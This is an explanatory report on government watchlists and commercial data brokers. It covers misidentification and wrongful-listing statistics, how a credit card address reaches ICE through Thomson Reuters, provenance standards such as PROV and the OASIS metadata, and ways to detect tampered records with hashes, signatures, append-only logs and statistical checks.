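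The fullest recent public account of the watchlist is a January 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The Board put the number of people on the list at about 1.1 million. Roughly 6,000 of them are Americans, according to Just Security's critique of the report, *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*.

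A watchlist can wrongly harm someone in two ways. A screener may mistake a traveller for a listed person, a record linkage failure that more identifying details can prevent. Or an agency may have listed someone without good grounds. Better matching does not help that person, because a fingerprint can prove that a traveller is the listed person but not that the listing was justified.

### Mistaking someone for a listed person

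According to Just Security, the board found that 40% of the people screeners first flagged as potential matches were not the listed person. That rate may be acceptable for a first pass if someone resolves the doubt quickly and the person waiting barely notices. But at a roadside stop, a police officer may treat the driver as a possible terrorist while the centre checks the match.

Travellers who have had trouble at an airport or a border can file an inquiry with the Department of Homeland Security. The oversight board counted 370 people who complained in 2022 that they were on the watchlist, of whom nine were. Screeners did not necessarily mistake the other 361 for listed people. GAO examined about 20,000 inquiries that US citizens, nationals and permanent residents filed between December 2021 and September 2023, and found that the vast majority had nothing to do with the watchlist. For example,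 airport staff had selected some of these travellers at random.

Only 289 of the 20,000 inquiries came from people who were on the list or whom screeners had mistaken for someone on it:

| Outcome | People | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the list with no change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the list | 88 | 31% |
| Never on the list, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 | 3% |

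So 268 people who were on the list filed inquiries in under two years, which seems inconsistent with the board's count of nine in 2022. The difference is probably because those nine had said they believed they were listed, while most of the others had only reported what happened to them, such as repeated searches or a refused application for faster border checks. Agencies don't tell people they are on the list, so many would not have known what to allege.

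The 21 cases of mistaken identity are certainly an undercount. These inquiries cover only travel, so the figure leaves out drivers whom the police confused with someone on the list. It also leaves out anyone who was searched and did not complain.

Agencies can correct a mistaken match without changing the watchlist. Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, can create an override record so its officers stop referring a wrongly matched traveller for a second inspection. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, keeps a "Cleared List" of people it has previously misidentified. Travellers may also receive a seven-digit number to enter when they book a flight. In the linkage model, this number is a new field with a very small u, since a listed person with the same name would not have it.

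These corrections come only after an agency has noticed the mistake or the traveller has complained. To prevent more mistakes in the first place, the government added a new kind of identifying data, which it has not disclosed, to the watchlist in 2023 and extended it to the whole list in 2024. The oversight board recommended that the agencies test whether the data make misidentification less likely, which suggests that they had not yet established this. GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies in a non-public version of its review.

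### Listing someone without good grounds

Intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people for the watchlist, and the Threat Screening Center accepts or rejects them. Most parts of the list require reasonable suspicion that a person has engaged, is engaging, or intends to engage in terrorism. The No Fly List, which bars people from flights to, from, or over the United States, also requires evidence of a more specific threat, such as an attack on an aircraft. Another group, called watchlist exceptions, contains people who do not meet the reasonable suspicion standard but have some connection to a known or suspected terrorist.

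A person can therefore be on the list for anything from a suspected plan to attack an aircraft to knowing someone under suspicion. A screening system that stored list membership as a single yes-or-no field would treat all these cases alike.

The Just Security article, whose writers had already criticised the watchlists in a 2023 report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the tests are too weak. An official need only think that someone might meet the criteria, even if the person probably does not. Officials may also take race, religion or national origin into account, as long as it is not the only reason. The article cites an analysis of leaked watchlist data by the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, which found that almost all the names were Muslim. The analysis cannot show how many entries lacked good grounds, but it does mean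 that mistakes of either kind will fall mostly on Muslims. The board did not look into long-standing complaints about this.

The oversight board urged the agencies to keep the information on the list current, accurate and reliable. A listing can go out of date even if the original suspicion was reasonable, for example if the person has since cut ties with a suspect. The board confirmed that the government prioritises gathering new information over reviewing old entries. The board recommended regular reviews, with a more active check of the evidence against Americans, and asked the agencies to assess whether recording "mitigating information" improves accuracy. The agencies would not let the board explain this term, but it presumably means evidence in the person's favour.

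The best available evidence on wrongful listing comes from the outcomes of complaints. Just Security reports the board's finding that about a third of the 268 listed Americans who sought redress in 2022 and 2023 were removed from the list. GAO puts removals at 31% (88 of 289), but its total includes 21 people who were never listed. Without them, the rate is 33% (88 of 268). Since the totals then match, the board and GAO almost certainly counted the same people, and their figures should be treated as one finding.

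A third is high, but it is not the error rate of the list. GAO describes three reasons for removing someone: the information against the person may prove false, an agency may have put an innocent traveller's details into a suspect's record (a false link inside the watchlist), or the person's circumstances may have changed. In the last case, the original listing could have been justified. The published figures do not separate these reasons. People who complain may also have stronger cases than those who don't, and the 268 are a small part of the roughly 6,000 Americans on the list.

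The figure also does not show that the 171 people who stayed on the list belonged there. The government reviewed its own evidence and usually did not let complainants see it, which left them little chance of disproving the accusations against them.

Long before the board raised doubts about the list's quality, the Justice Department's inspector general found several times that the watchlists were full of errors, according to Just Security. Those findings cannot be used as a current error rate, because the agencies have since changed both the data they hold and how they check it.

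### Lists that companies sell

A company can sell a government's list, as TransUnion did, or compile its own. World-Check, owned by the London Stock Exchange Group, is one of the best-known privately compiled lists. Banks buy it to screen customers. It covers people under sanctions, politicians, and people whom news reports have linked to crime.

A bank that uses such a list can make both of the errors described above. It may confuse a customer with a listed person, though it can usually reduce that risk by comparing birth dates, nationalities and other details in its own files. The bank will find it harder to check whether the listing is justified. A sanctions designation is an official act that anyone can look up, but an entry based on press coverage depends on what a journalist wrote and how the company's researcher read it. The article may have been wrong, or a prosecutor may later have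 dropped the case.

A bank should therefore treat sanctions entries differently from entries based on news stories. A confirmed match to a sanctions list can settle whether the bank may take the customer's business, while a confirmed match to a news-based entry means only that there is a story to read. A system that turned both into the same risk flag would hide that difference from the employee who has to decide.

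### The case for secrecy

The US government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the terrorist watchlist. According to GAO's summary, the government mainly argues that telling suspects their status could reveal how investigators found them. Suspects might then change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence.

For the same reason, agencies don't tell people that they are not listed. If they did, anyone who received no answer could conclude that they were on the list, and a terrorist group could have each member file an inquiry to find out which of them were unknown to the authorities. One member of the oversight board, Beth Williams, also supported secrecy and dissented.

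The argument is serious, but the government already makes an exception for the people it considers most dangerous. Americans refused boarding because they are on the No Fly List can learn their status and, where possible, the reasons for it, then submit evidence and appeal. The refusal has usually revealed their status already, so confirming it does little to harm investigations.

The board proposed extending this reasoning to the Selectee List, whose members face extra screening at airports. It recommended that the government tell Americans they are on the list if they have filed a complaint and officers have sent them for further inspection several times. Such people must already suspect that they are listed, but they would still learn something from confirmation, because random selection or a criminal record can also lead to repeated searches. The board also suggested letting lawyers with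 security clearance see the classified evidence, so that they could challenge it on a listed person's behalf without showing it to that person.

Just Security argues that these changes would still leave most listed people without a remedy. The redress process covers only travel, although some people have alleged that a listing led banks to freeze their accounts. Citizens of other countries, including close allies, would not benefit from the new disclosures. People removed from the No Fly List can also be put back on it for substantially the same reasons.

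The existing exception has helped very few people. In the period GAO studied, nine Americans asked why they were on the No Fly List. The government moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. One person appealed to the head of the Transportation Security Administration and stayed on the list.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the list as a whole. The agencies stopped the board from publishing some information of a kind they had previously let it disclose. Days after the report came out, President Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members. By April 2026, Williams was the only member left, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

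## Tracing where a record came from

A record's provenance is its documented origin, every organisation that handled it and every processing step it went through before it reached the buyer. If an agency puts a traveller on a watchlist without good grounds, the traveller needs to know what the listing was based on. Anyone with a wrong record in a broker's file has the same need.

### Why provenance is not accuracy or lawfulness

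A record can be traced fully to its source and still be false. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* checked the deeds for a sample of 37 house sales in Cook County, Illinois, for which the data broker ATTOM and the county gave different prices. In two cases, ATTOM had the price from the deed as first published, which the county had since corrected. ATTOM could have traced each of these wrong prices to an official document.

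A true record can also be stolen. The technology news site 404 Media found in *The Secret Weapon Hackers Can Use to Dox Nearly Anyone in America* that criminals in 2023 were selling Americans' personal details through a bot for $15 in Bitcoin. The details were worth buying because they were usually genuine. They appeared to come from credit headers, the identifying information that the three big credit bureaus hold on most American adults.

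People can also agree on where data came from but disagree about whether the buyer should have it. In August 2026, more than 20 advocacy groups wrote to the head of Thomson Reuters, which sells personal data to US agencies. In the letter, *End the Sale of Commercial Surveillance Products Circumventing Fourth Amendment Protections* (EPIC, 2026), the groups argue that agencies should not be able to buy information they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but accept that loopholes in current law may allow it.

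Provenance is still worth having because it helps a buyer decide where to look and what to doubt. A landlord who knows that an address came from a card application in 2019 can allow for its age, which wouldn't be possible if the address were only labeled "verified".

### From a credit card to an immigration agency

In July 2026, 404 Media's *You Opened a Credit Card. ICE Now Knows Where You Live* traced an address from a bank customer to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people. The reporters used government procurement records and internal company documents.

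When someone opens a credit card or changes the address on an existing one, the card issuer passes the address to the credit bureaus, which put it in the person's credit header. According to *Open a credit card, and ICE learns where you live* (Toohey, 2026), Equifax and Experian supply headers to CLEAR, an investigation tool from Thomson Reuters, and ICE buys access to CLEAR. ICE also uses ELITE, an app built by the software company Palantir, to choose which neighbourhoods to raid. ELITE shows possible targets on a map and gives each person's address a confidence score, which is meant to indicate how likely the person is to live there now.

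| Who holds the address | What they can record | What may be lost at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Card issuer | The applicant gave this address on this date | Whether it was a home or only a postal address, and whether the issuer checked it |
| Equifax or Experian | The address, with the person's name and contact details | Which lender supplied it, and whether other lenders had a different one |
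| Thomson Reuters | The address in a profile, beside utility, vehicle and other records | Whether it came from the person's own account or a relative's |
| ICE, using ELITE | The address and a confidence score | Which sources produced the score, and how old they were |

The reporting establishes the order of the companies. The last column is an inference about what information is lost if a company passes on an address without its history.

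The link between CLEAR and ELITE is the least certain. 404 Media's earlier story *How Thomson Reuters Powers ICE and Palantir* reported that internal ICE material named "CLEAR" as one source of ELITE's addresses, alongside government agencies such as the health department. Two officials at the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, believed this meant the Thomson Reuters product. Thomson Reuters declined to comment. According to Toohey, the July investigation also drew on an internal guide showing that ELITE uses CLEAR to rate its confidence in an address. The connection is therefore very likely, but how much CLEAR affects the score is unknown.

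A Thomson Reuters employee told 404 Media that the data was "way worse than people expect". For example, a relative's address can get into someone's profile through a shared bill. An officer who sees only a score of, say, 85 can't tell that the address came from a relative's phone bill. Knowing that would give the officer a reason to check the address before knocking on the door.

ICE has since expanded the arrangement. It planned to give Thomson Reuters $125 million of work without competition, but withdrew the plan in August 2026 after public criticism. *TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA* (Smith, 2026) reports that in September ICE gave the company a five-year agreement for the same amount anyway. *ICE’s $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems* (Kimery, 2026) connects the deal to ICE's investigative and biometric systems, so an address may reach systems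 beyond ELITE.

### Why brokers withhold their sources

*Hidden Errors in Big Data* notes that brokers generally do not publish where their data came from or how they processed it. Publishing a list of suppliers would let competitors go to the same suppliers and undercut the broker. A supplier may also have made confidentiality a condition of the sale.

A broker can also lose a supplier because of publicity. NCTUE, a utility industry data exchange, pledged to stop selling consumer data after sustained public pressure over ICE's use of the data. Thomson Reuters quickly said it would find another way to get the information, according to a coalition letter from the National Consumer Law Center (2023). A customer who searched CLEAR before and after such a change might see the same kind of address in the same field, with no sign of the new source.

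Sometimes the broker doesn't know the source. A broker that bought a file from another may know only the seller's name. Property brokers also gather records from thousands of local offices with different reporting practices, and some brokers fill gaps with values they have calculated. Unless a broker labels those values when it creates them, its staff may later be unable to tell them from the ones a clerk recorded.

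Trade secrecy is a fair reason for a data seller not to publish its supplier list, but a much weaker reason to withhold the list from a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement and will use the data to make decisions about people.

### Ways of writing provenance down

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for provenance called *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013). The model describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is the thing whose history somebody wants to record, such as a file or an address. An activity, such as merging two databases, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

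PROV, as the model is called, then states how these are related. Suppose Thomson Reuters merges an address from an Equifax header into a profile. In PROV's notation, with invented names for the items, that step could be written:

```
used(merge, header_address)
wasGeneratedBy(profile_address, merge)
wasDerivedFrom(profile_address, header_address)
wasAssociatedWith(merge, ThomsonReuters)
```

The first two lines show that the merge took in the header address and produced the profile address. The third shows that the profile address came from the header address, and the fourth identifies the company responsible.

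The third line is needed because a process can use something that its result does not derive from. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, a broker's merge may take in a dozen addresses for one person and keep only one. A log of everything that went in and came out would not show which address the broker kept.

PROV also records each version of a changing thing as a separate entity. The address as the applicant typed it and the address after Equifax has tidied the spelling would each have an entry, so a later user could find the step where a flat number went missing. PROV can record who wrote a provenance statement, but it cannot check whether the statement is true.

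Other methods describe a whole dataset. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets", modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The dataset's creators answer set questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it should and should not be used for, and who maintains it. A lender reading a good datasheet for a marketing file would learn that the broker had estimated the incomes in the file.

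The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, developed standards meant for software to read. Lisa Bobbitt, a Cisco engineer, lists their eight categories of information in a talk, *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*: source, lineage (what has happened to the data), legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions.

OASIS, an industry standards body, took over this work in January 2025, in a committee that Bobbitt co-chairs. Its version is called Data Provenance Metadata 1.0. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft dated 7 May 2026 for public review until 12 June. OASIS does not appear to have published a final version since.

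For decisions about individuals, the level of detail matters more than the choice of standard. OASIS's *Call for Participation* describes tagging data down to databases, tables and columns. A tag on an address column can list credit headers, utility bills and vehicle registrations as sources, but an officer can't use it to find out which of these produced a particular person's address. That requires an entry for each record, which PROV allows but which costs far more to store and maintain.

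### A provenance entry for one address

Such an entry might look like this for the address on the route above. The person, address and dates are invented.

| Field | Sample entry | Can the deployer test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Lives at 14 Elm Street, Apartment 2 | Yes, by asking the person or checking a recent document |
| Origin | Credit card application | Only if the card issuer will confirm it |
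| Date observed | 3 March 2026 | Only for plausibility |
| Method | Observed: the applicant typed it | No |
| First transfer | Card issuer to Equifax, 31 March 2026 | No |
| Second transfer | Equifax to Thomson Reuters, 9 April 2026 | Only with access to Thomson Reuters' delivery logs |
| Processing | Added to a profile after name, birth date and Social Security number matched | Partly, by repeating the match |
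| Third transfer | Thomson Reuters to ICE, 20 April 2026 | Yes, against the deployer's own logs |
| Permitted uses | Criminal investigations; no deportation based solely on immigration status | The contract's wording, yes; limits set by earlier suppliers, no |

The deployer can test the statement in this entry and the last delivery, but has to take most of what the entry records between them on trust. Testing the statement also doesn't prove where it came from, since the person may well live at 14 Elm Street even though the address came from a pizza delivery app. Digital signatures and hashes could show that nobody had changed the entry since a company signed it, but not that the company filled it in correctly.

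A deployer can still catch some false entries. Someone must observe an address before any company can pass it on, so the dates should follow that order. If 100,000 addresses share one "date observed", that is probably the day the broker loaded the file. The deployer could also look up employees who have recently moved, with their permission. They know whom they told about the new address and when, so they can often tell whether the stated origin is possible.

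The last row is harder to apply than it looks. In a statement quoted in Democracy Docket's *ICE backs off exclusive voter fraud contract with Thomson Reuters*, the company said it prohibits using CLEAR to track people in order to deport them "solely on the basis of the individual's immigration status". Yet the contract directs the company to help identify "violations of U.S. immigration and customs laws", according to The Week's *ICE is using a major data broker to mine for ‘fraud’*. The word "solely" makes the two compatible, because an officer who also suspects fraud may search for the same person at the same address. A field for permitted uses records the rule, but somebody still has to check what the officer was doing.

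### What buyers can get by contract

A deployer that cannot see a broker's sources can negotiate, before signing, for a list of the suppliers behind each field and for notice when a supplier changes. Without that notice, the list could go out of date, as the NCTUE case suggests.

The deployer can also ask for a warranty, which is a promise that certain facts are true, such as that the broker collected the data lawfully and has labelled every inferred value. The deployer can claim compensation if the promise is false, which gives the broker a reason to be careful but doesn't help an applicant who has already lost a flat. A broker that bought the data from another broker may have no way of knowing whether its promise is true.

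An audit right lets the deployer inspect the broker's records, and would let it check more of the sample entry. The right normally covers only the company that signed the contract. The deployer could trace the address back to Equifax only if Thomson Reuters had its own audit right and was willing to use it.

In the industry's own account of good practice, brokers mostly check their customers, rather than customers checking the data. CIPL's *Data Stewardship and Accountability* (2026), from a policy centre at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, describes brokers that inspect customers' premises, audit them at random and make them certify why they need the data. Some brokers also "seed" their files with made-up records that will reveal a customer who resells the file. These measures protect the broker's product and protect people from misuse of their data, but they do not help a customer find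 out whether the data is any good. The paper's closest example of such help is an "ethical data sourcing" programme that Acxiom began in 2004, but it does not explain how the programme works.

Some buyers have much more bargaining power than others. An agency with $125 million to spend could make a source list a condition of the contract, but a landlord who buys one tenant report at a time has to accept the standard terms.

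### What the person can find out

State privacy laws make it easier for people to find out who received a record than where it came from. CalMatters and its partners could name Acxiom's customers because Oregon and Minnesota require a business to list the companies that received personal data from it. Neither law requires the business to name the company it got the data from. The list may also not be specific to the person who asks for it, since an Oregon business can choose to list everyone it has disclosed any personal data to, and a Minnesota business can do so if it keeps no separate list for each person.

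Someone who finds a wrong address in a broker's file would therefore have to guess which companies supplied it and ask each for its list of recipients. California requires businesses to disclose the categories of their sources, so a resident may learn only that an address came from "data brokers". European law goes further and gives people a right to available information about a record's source.

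Even the forward route probably won't work for the credit card address. The Oregon and Minnesota laws exempt data that companies handle under the federal financial privacy law, which covers much of what a bank passes to a credit bureau. The FCRA would help if it applied, because it requires companies that sell the reports it covers to tell people the sources of most of the information in their files. But CDIA (2025), the trade association for credit bureaus and background-check companies, maintains that regulators have consistently treated credit header data as outside that Act. Senator Ron Wyden told 404 Media that Americans cannot opt out of this trade. Most would also have trouble finding out that their address was part of it.

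### Whether organisations use the standards

IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) is the best account of those standards in use. IBM asked staff with different levels of experience to describe several kinds of dataset using the standards, and its AI ethics teams checked the descriptions for completeness and accuracy. IBM reports that it cleared new datasets for use faster and saw early signs of better data quality.

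This is modest evidence, because IBM gives no figures and acknowledges that it changed other technology and processes at the same time. It was one of 19 companies that wrote the standards, so it had an interest in their success. It was also clearing datasets for building and testing AI models, where one wrong record matters little. And its reviewers could meet the people who had written the descriptions, which a data broker's customer usually cannot do.

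Few people seem to have been involved in the OASIS version. In May 2025 a committee member remarked in OASIS's *Help in resolving comment on source/provenance/use on PR#20* (2025) that only six people were following the draft on GitHub, where the committee was writing it. A year later the committee had eight voting members. Bobbitt (2026) called the vote on the draft in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, and all six votes in favour came from employees of Cisco, IBM and the firm Blue Street Data. None came from Microsoft or Intel, which had helped to propose the committee, or from any large consumer data broker.

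## Detecting tampering

A record has integrity if nobody has changed it without authority since a stated point, such as the moment the broker sent it. Tampering means deliberately altering, inserting or removing records without authority. Suppose a landlord's background check says that a court convicted an applicant on 14 June 2021, when the real date was 14 June 2011. The wrong year is an honest error if a clerk mistyped it and tampering if someone paid an employee of the broker to change it, but the landlord sees the same date either way.

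Old or missing data can look like tampering. If a court sets aside a conviction after a broker records it, the record is out of date even though nobody tampered with it. If a conviction is missing from the file, the broker may never have collected it, or somebody may have deleted it. The cause matters because the broker can simply correct a typing error, but after tampering it has to check every other record the same person could have changed.

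Some organisations use "integrity" more broadly. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, quotes a definition that also covers where data came from and how far people can trust it. A buyer whose contract promises "data integrity" should ask which meaning the broker intends.

### Who could alter a record

False information can enter a record at its source. In January 2023 a Kentucky man, Jesse Kipf, used a doctor's login to get into Hawaii's death registry. He created a record of his own death and certified it with the doctor's digital signature, partly to avoid paying child support. Many government databases then listed him as dead, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pulaski County Man Sentenced for Cyber Intrusion and Aggravated Identity Theft*. A broker that copied the entry from one of those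 databases would have had no reason to doubt it.

An insider can alter records at the broker. Prosecutors allege that two men paid an employee of the credit bureau TransUnion in late 2016 to improve their own credit histories and those of clients of a credit repair business. According to the complaint described in *Georgian implicated in scheme to change credit scores* (Norder, 2021), the employee removed unfavourable information and raised the available credit of about 80 people. Many of them then got credit and often missed payments. The bribes totalled more than $22,000 according to the complaint, but $40,000 according to the indictment of the two men, cited in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men From North Carolina and Georgia Charged With Scheme*. An outside intruder could make the same changes, but would need to be able to edit files as well as read them.

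Records are also exposed to tampering on their way to the buyer. Around 2000, banks used software from Teledata Communications to download reports from the three big credit bureaus. The U.S. Department of Justice later accused a former help-desk worker there of taking part in a scheme to steal reports, which had more than 30,000 victims. An attacker who controlled such a link might also be able to change the reports. After delivery, the deployer's own staff could change them.

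People can try to improve their own scores without tampering with the data. Someone who pays off a credit card just before the bank reports the balance may get a higher score, but every record is still true. Someone who gives an insurer a friend's address in a safer area is reporting false information to the source. Someone who pays a bureau employee to edit the file is tampering.

### How common alteration is

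There are few documented cases of someone deliberately altering a data broker's records, and the TransUnion case is the clearest. Theft is far better documented. By October 2026, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Chronology* had collected 105,511 breach notifications from nearly 40,000 incidents, though these cover every kind of organisation, not only data brokers.

Several recent thefts involved companies whose data are used to make decisions about people. LexisNexis, which has sold ICE access to its investigation database, confirmed in May 2025 that a breach had affected more than 364,000 people. The attackers got in through another company's software development platform. *The Cybersecurity Risk at the Heart of Federal Immigration Enforcement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites this breach and points out that no federal law requires brokers to meet the government's own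 cybersecurity standards.

In September 2026 hackers offered scans of 153 million driving licences for sale. IDScan, a company that checks identity documents, then confirmed that an intruder may have copied its customers' data (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*). *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that 13 million people were affected, based on a notice the company filed.

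In March 2026, an intruder obtained files from C-Track, a case management system for courts run by a Thomson Reuters subsidiary. The company did not notice until 30 June, according to Martin (2026), in *US and Canadian court data exposed in Thomson Reuters breach*. The breach affected courts in at least 12 states. Martin describes no altered files, but the breach has worrying implications for tampering because auditors use court files as the ground truth. An intruder who could edit them would be changing the records people use to catch errors elsewhere.

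Published cases probably understate how often people alter records. State laws require companies to notify people whose data has been stolen, and thieves who put data up for sale draw attention to the theft. But an altered record looks like any other wrong record, and a person whose score has gone up will not complain. Theft can make tampering easier. Someone with a scan of another person's licence might pass an identity check and change that person's address at a bank, and the false address would then reach brokers through a routine update.

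Even so, a buyer who finds a wrong record should suspect an honest error first. Stewart, for example, blamed poor matching for the false charges in the New Jersey audit. Tampering deserves separate attention because the person doing it will choose to change the records that affect a decision.

### Poisoned training data and falsified inputs

Someone who alters the data used to train a model can affect many people at once. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards agency, calls this data poisoning. For example, an attacker might mark thousands of repaid loans from one district as defaults, so that a lender's model underrates applicants from there.

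Changing one applicant's conviction date just before a decision affects only that applicant's result and leaves the model unchanged. An attacker can also target particular results through the training data, by planting examples that change the model's output in a few chosen cases. NIST describes this as targeted poisoning.

A falsified record also differs from what NIST calls an evasion attack, in which the attacker makes a small change to an input so that the model misclassifies it. NIST cites evasion attacks on financial models. A person would typically still classify the altered input correctly, so developers can reduce the danger by training the model on altered inputs with the correct labels. Such training would not help with a false conviction date, because the date would mislead a person too.

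For training data, NSA recommends removing suspicious outliers, adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, and combining several models so that an attack affects only some of them. NSA also warns that poisoning data from the open web can be cheap. Attackers could control enough of some large public datasets to poison them for $1,000 or less by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still point to. Those datasets are not files on named individuals, but a broker that collects personal details from websites also depends on whoever controls the pages.

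None of these methods protects an individual applicant from a single false record. A deployer that wants to provide that protection needs to know whether the record was correct when it left the broker and whether it has changed since.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a different one.

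For example, a toy hash function could take the conviction date as eight digits and start with a total of zero. For each digit, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the digit, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 9,973. The final total is the hash. The table shows the total after each digit for the true date and for a date with one digit changed.

| Date | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th (the hash) |
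|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20110614 | 2 | 62 | 1923 | 9749 | 3029 | 4148 | 8913 | **7036** |
| 20210614 | 2 | 62 | 1924 | 9780 | 3990 | 4020 | 4945 | **3704** |

The totals differ by only 1 at the altered digit, but each later step multiplies the difference. A buyer who knows the hash should be 7036 can tell that 20210614 is not the date the broker hashed.

The toy function has only 9,973 possible results, so a forger could easily find another date with the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose hashes are 256 binary digits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

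To use a hash, the buyer and the broker take three steps:

1. The broker hashes the file before sending it.
2. The broker gives the buyer the hash by a separate route, because an attacker who could change both the file and the hash would simply replace them together.
3. The buyer hashes the file that arrives and compares the results.

If the hashes match, the file is the one the broker hashed. If they differ, the buyer knows only that something changed. The cause may be an attacker, an interrupted download, or a program that saved the dates in another format.

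A digital signature ties the file to its sender. The broker creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file and was made with the private key. The buyer still has to be sure that the public key belongs to the broker. For this, the NSA recommends using a trusted certificate authority, an organisation that verifies who owns a key.

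If a broker hashes a delivery only as a whole file, proving that it contained one person's disputed record means producing the entire file. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose a delivery has four records, with hashes A, B, C and D. The broker hashes A and B together to get E, and C and D together to get F. It then hashes E and F together to get the root, a single hash for the whole delivery.

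To prove that the third record was in the delivery, a buyer needs only that record and the hashes D and E. Anyone can hash the record to get C, combine C with D to get F, combine E with F, and check that the result is the root. For a delivery of about a million records, the proof needs 20 other hashes. The broker should add a random number to each record before hashing it, since otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short record and test each guess against its hash.

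A broker could sign the root with a false date, so it is safer to deposit the root with an independent party that records when it arrived.

An append-only log makes it harder to rewrite the record of past deliveries. The broker adds an entry for each delivery and never overwrites an old one. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so a change to an old entry would alter every hash that follows. A broker with the only copy could still rebuild the whole log, but a buyer who had kept last month's final hash would notice.

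Suppose a landlord refuses an applicant in May because of a false eviction record, and the broker corrects the record in June. If the broker then denies sending the false version, the landlord can prove that it was in the May delivery. A deployer can get part of this protection without the broker's help. It can hash and sign each delivery on arrival, as the guidance recommends, and give the hash to an independent party. This lets it show that its own staff did not alter the file later, but not that the broker sent it.

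The guidance is voluntary. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends it to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. A landlord who buys tenant reports one at a time is unlikely to have the staff to follow it.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves who signed a record, but not that the record is true. The table shows which alterations a buyer could detect if the broker signed every file just before sending it.

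| Where the alteration happens | Example | Would checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| At the source | Kipf's false death record | No |
| Inside the broker, before signing | The TransUnion credit histories | No |
| On the way to the buyer | An attacker edits a report in transit | Yes |
| At the deployer | An employee edits the stored file | Yes, if someone checks the file again before using it |

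The check would miss the two real cases in the table. If the hospital, court or registry signed its records before the broker received them, a buyer could also detect changes made at the broker. That still would not have exposed Kipf, who had the doctor's login and could sign as the doctor.

A source can also issue false records deliberately. In April 2025 the Social Security Administration recorded over 6,000 living immigrants as dead to pressure them into leaving the United States, as Weissert and Hussein reported in *Social Security is classifying more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead* (2025). Nearly three dozen of them had to visit the agency's offices to prove they were alive, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* (2025). In early June the agency changed the group's status from dead to "unverified".

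Brookings' *Immigrants and the Social Security death master file* argues that false death entries for living people undermine the integrity of the Social Security system, which is true if integrity includes accuracy. But the agency that keeps the records made these entries itself, so the file still had integrity in the narrower sense that no unauthorized party had altered it. A bank could have verified the agency's signature on the file and still frozen a living customer's account.

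### Statistical checks

A signature cannot expose a false record that the broker signed, so a buyer also has to check the contents. One way is to compare each delivery with the previous one and list every record that was added, removed or changed. Addresses change often, but a birth date or a conviction date should change only when someone corrects it. If 20 conviction dates usually change each month and 400 change this month, the buyer should ask the broker why.

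A comparison of this kind helped uncover the alleged TransUnion scheme. Investigators at TD Bank noticed an unusual number of fraudulent car loans from one dealership near Atlanta. Norder reports that when the bank reviewed the files, it found credit scores far above those in earlier reports on the same borrowers. TransUnion then traced all the changes to one employee, who had not documented any reason for them. But the bank compared the reports only after it had lent the money, and it could not have done this for borrowers without an earlier report on file.

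The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is legitimate. About three million people die in the United States each year, or more than 8,000 a day, so the 6,300 false deaths in April 2025 amounted to less than a day's normal additions. A buyer who looked only at monthly totals could easily have missed them. A former official has alleged that the government also planned to mark 2.7 million more living people as dead, which would have been hard to overlook. The largest change, however, was a correction of nearly 50 million records, which the Social Security Administration announced in October 2026, according to Fox Business' *Social Security corrects nearly 50 million records in largest SSN cleanup* (2026). A buyer comparing deliveries before and after that cleanup could face millions of false alarms.

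NSA suggests that sudden changes in a system's data or performance are more likely to mean an attack, while gradual ones are more likely to be drift, where new data normally comes to differ from the data a model learned from. This distinction may help detect attacks on a whole model, but it works badly for records about individuals, because a careful attacker changes only a few records and an official correction can change millions overnight.

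The deployer can also use test records. It recruits volunteers whose details it has verified, looks them up in each delivery, and investigates any change the volunteers cannot explain. This is good for finding widespread damage but nearly useless against targeted changes, such as a bribed employee altering the files of people on a list. If someone has altered 1% of all records at random, 300 volunteers give about a 95% chance of catching at least one altered record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If someone instead alters 80 chosen files out of 200 million, the chance is about 1 in 8,000, even if the volunteers are as likely as anyone else to be among the 80.

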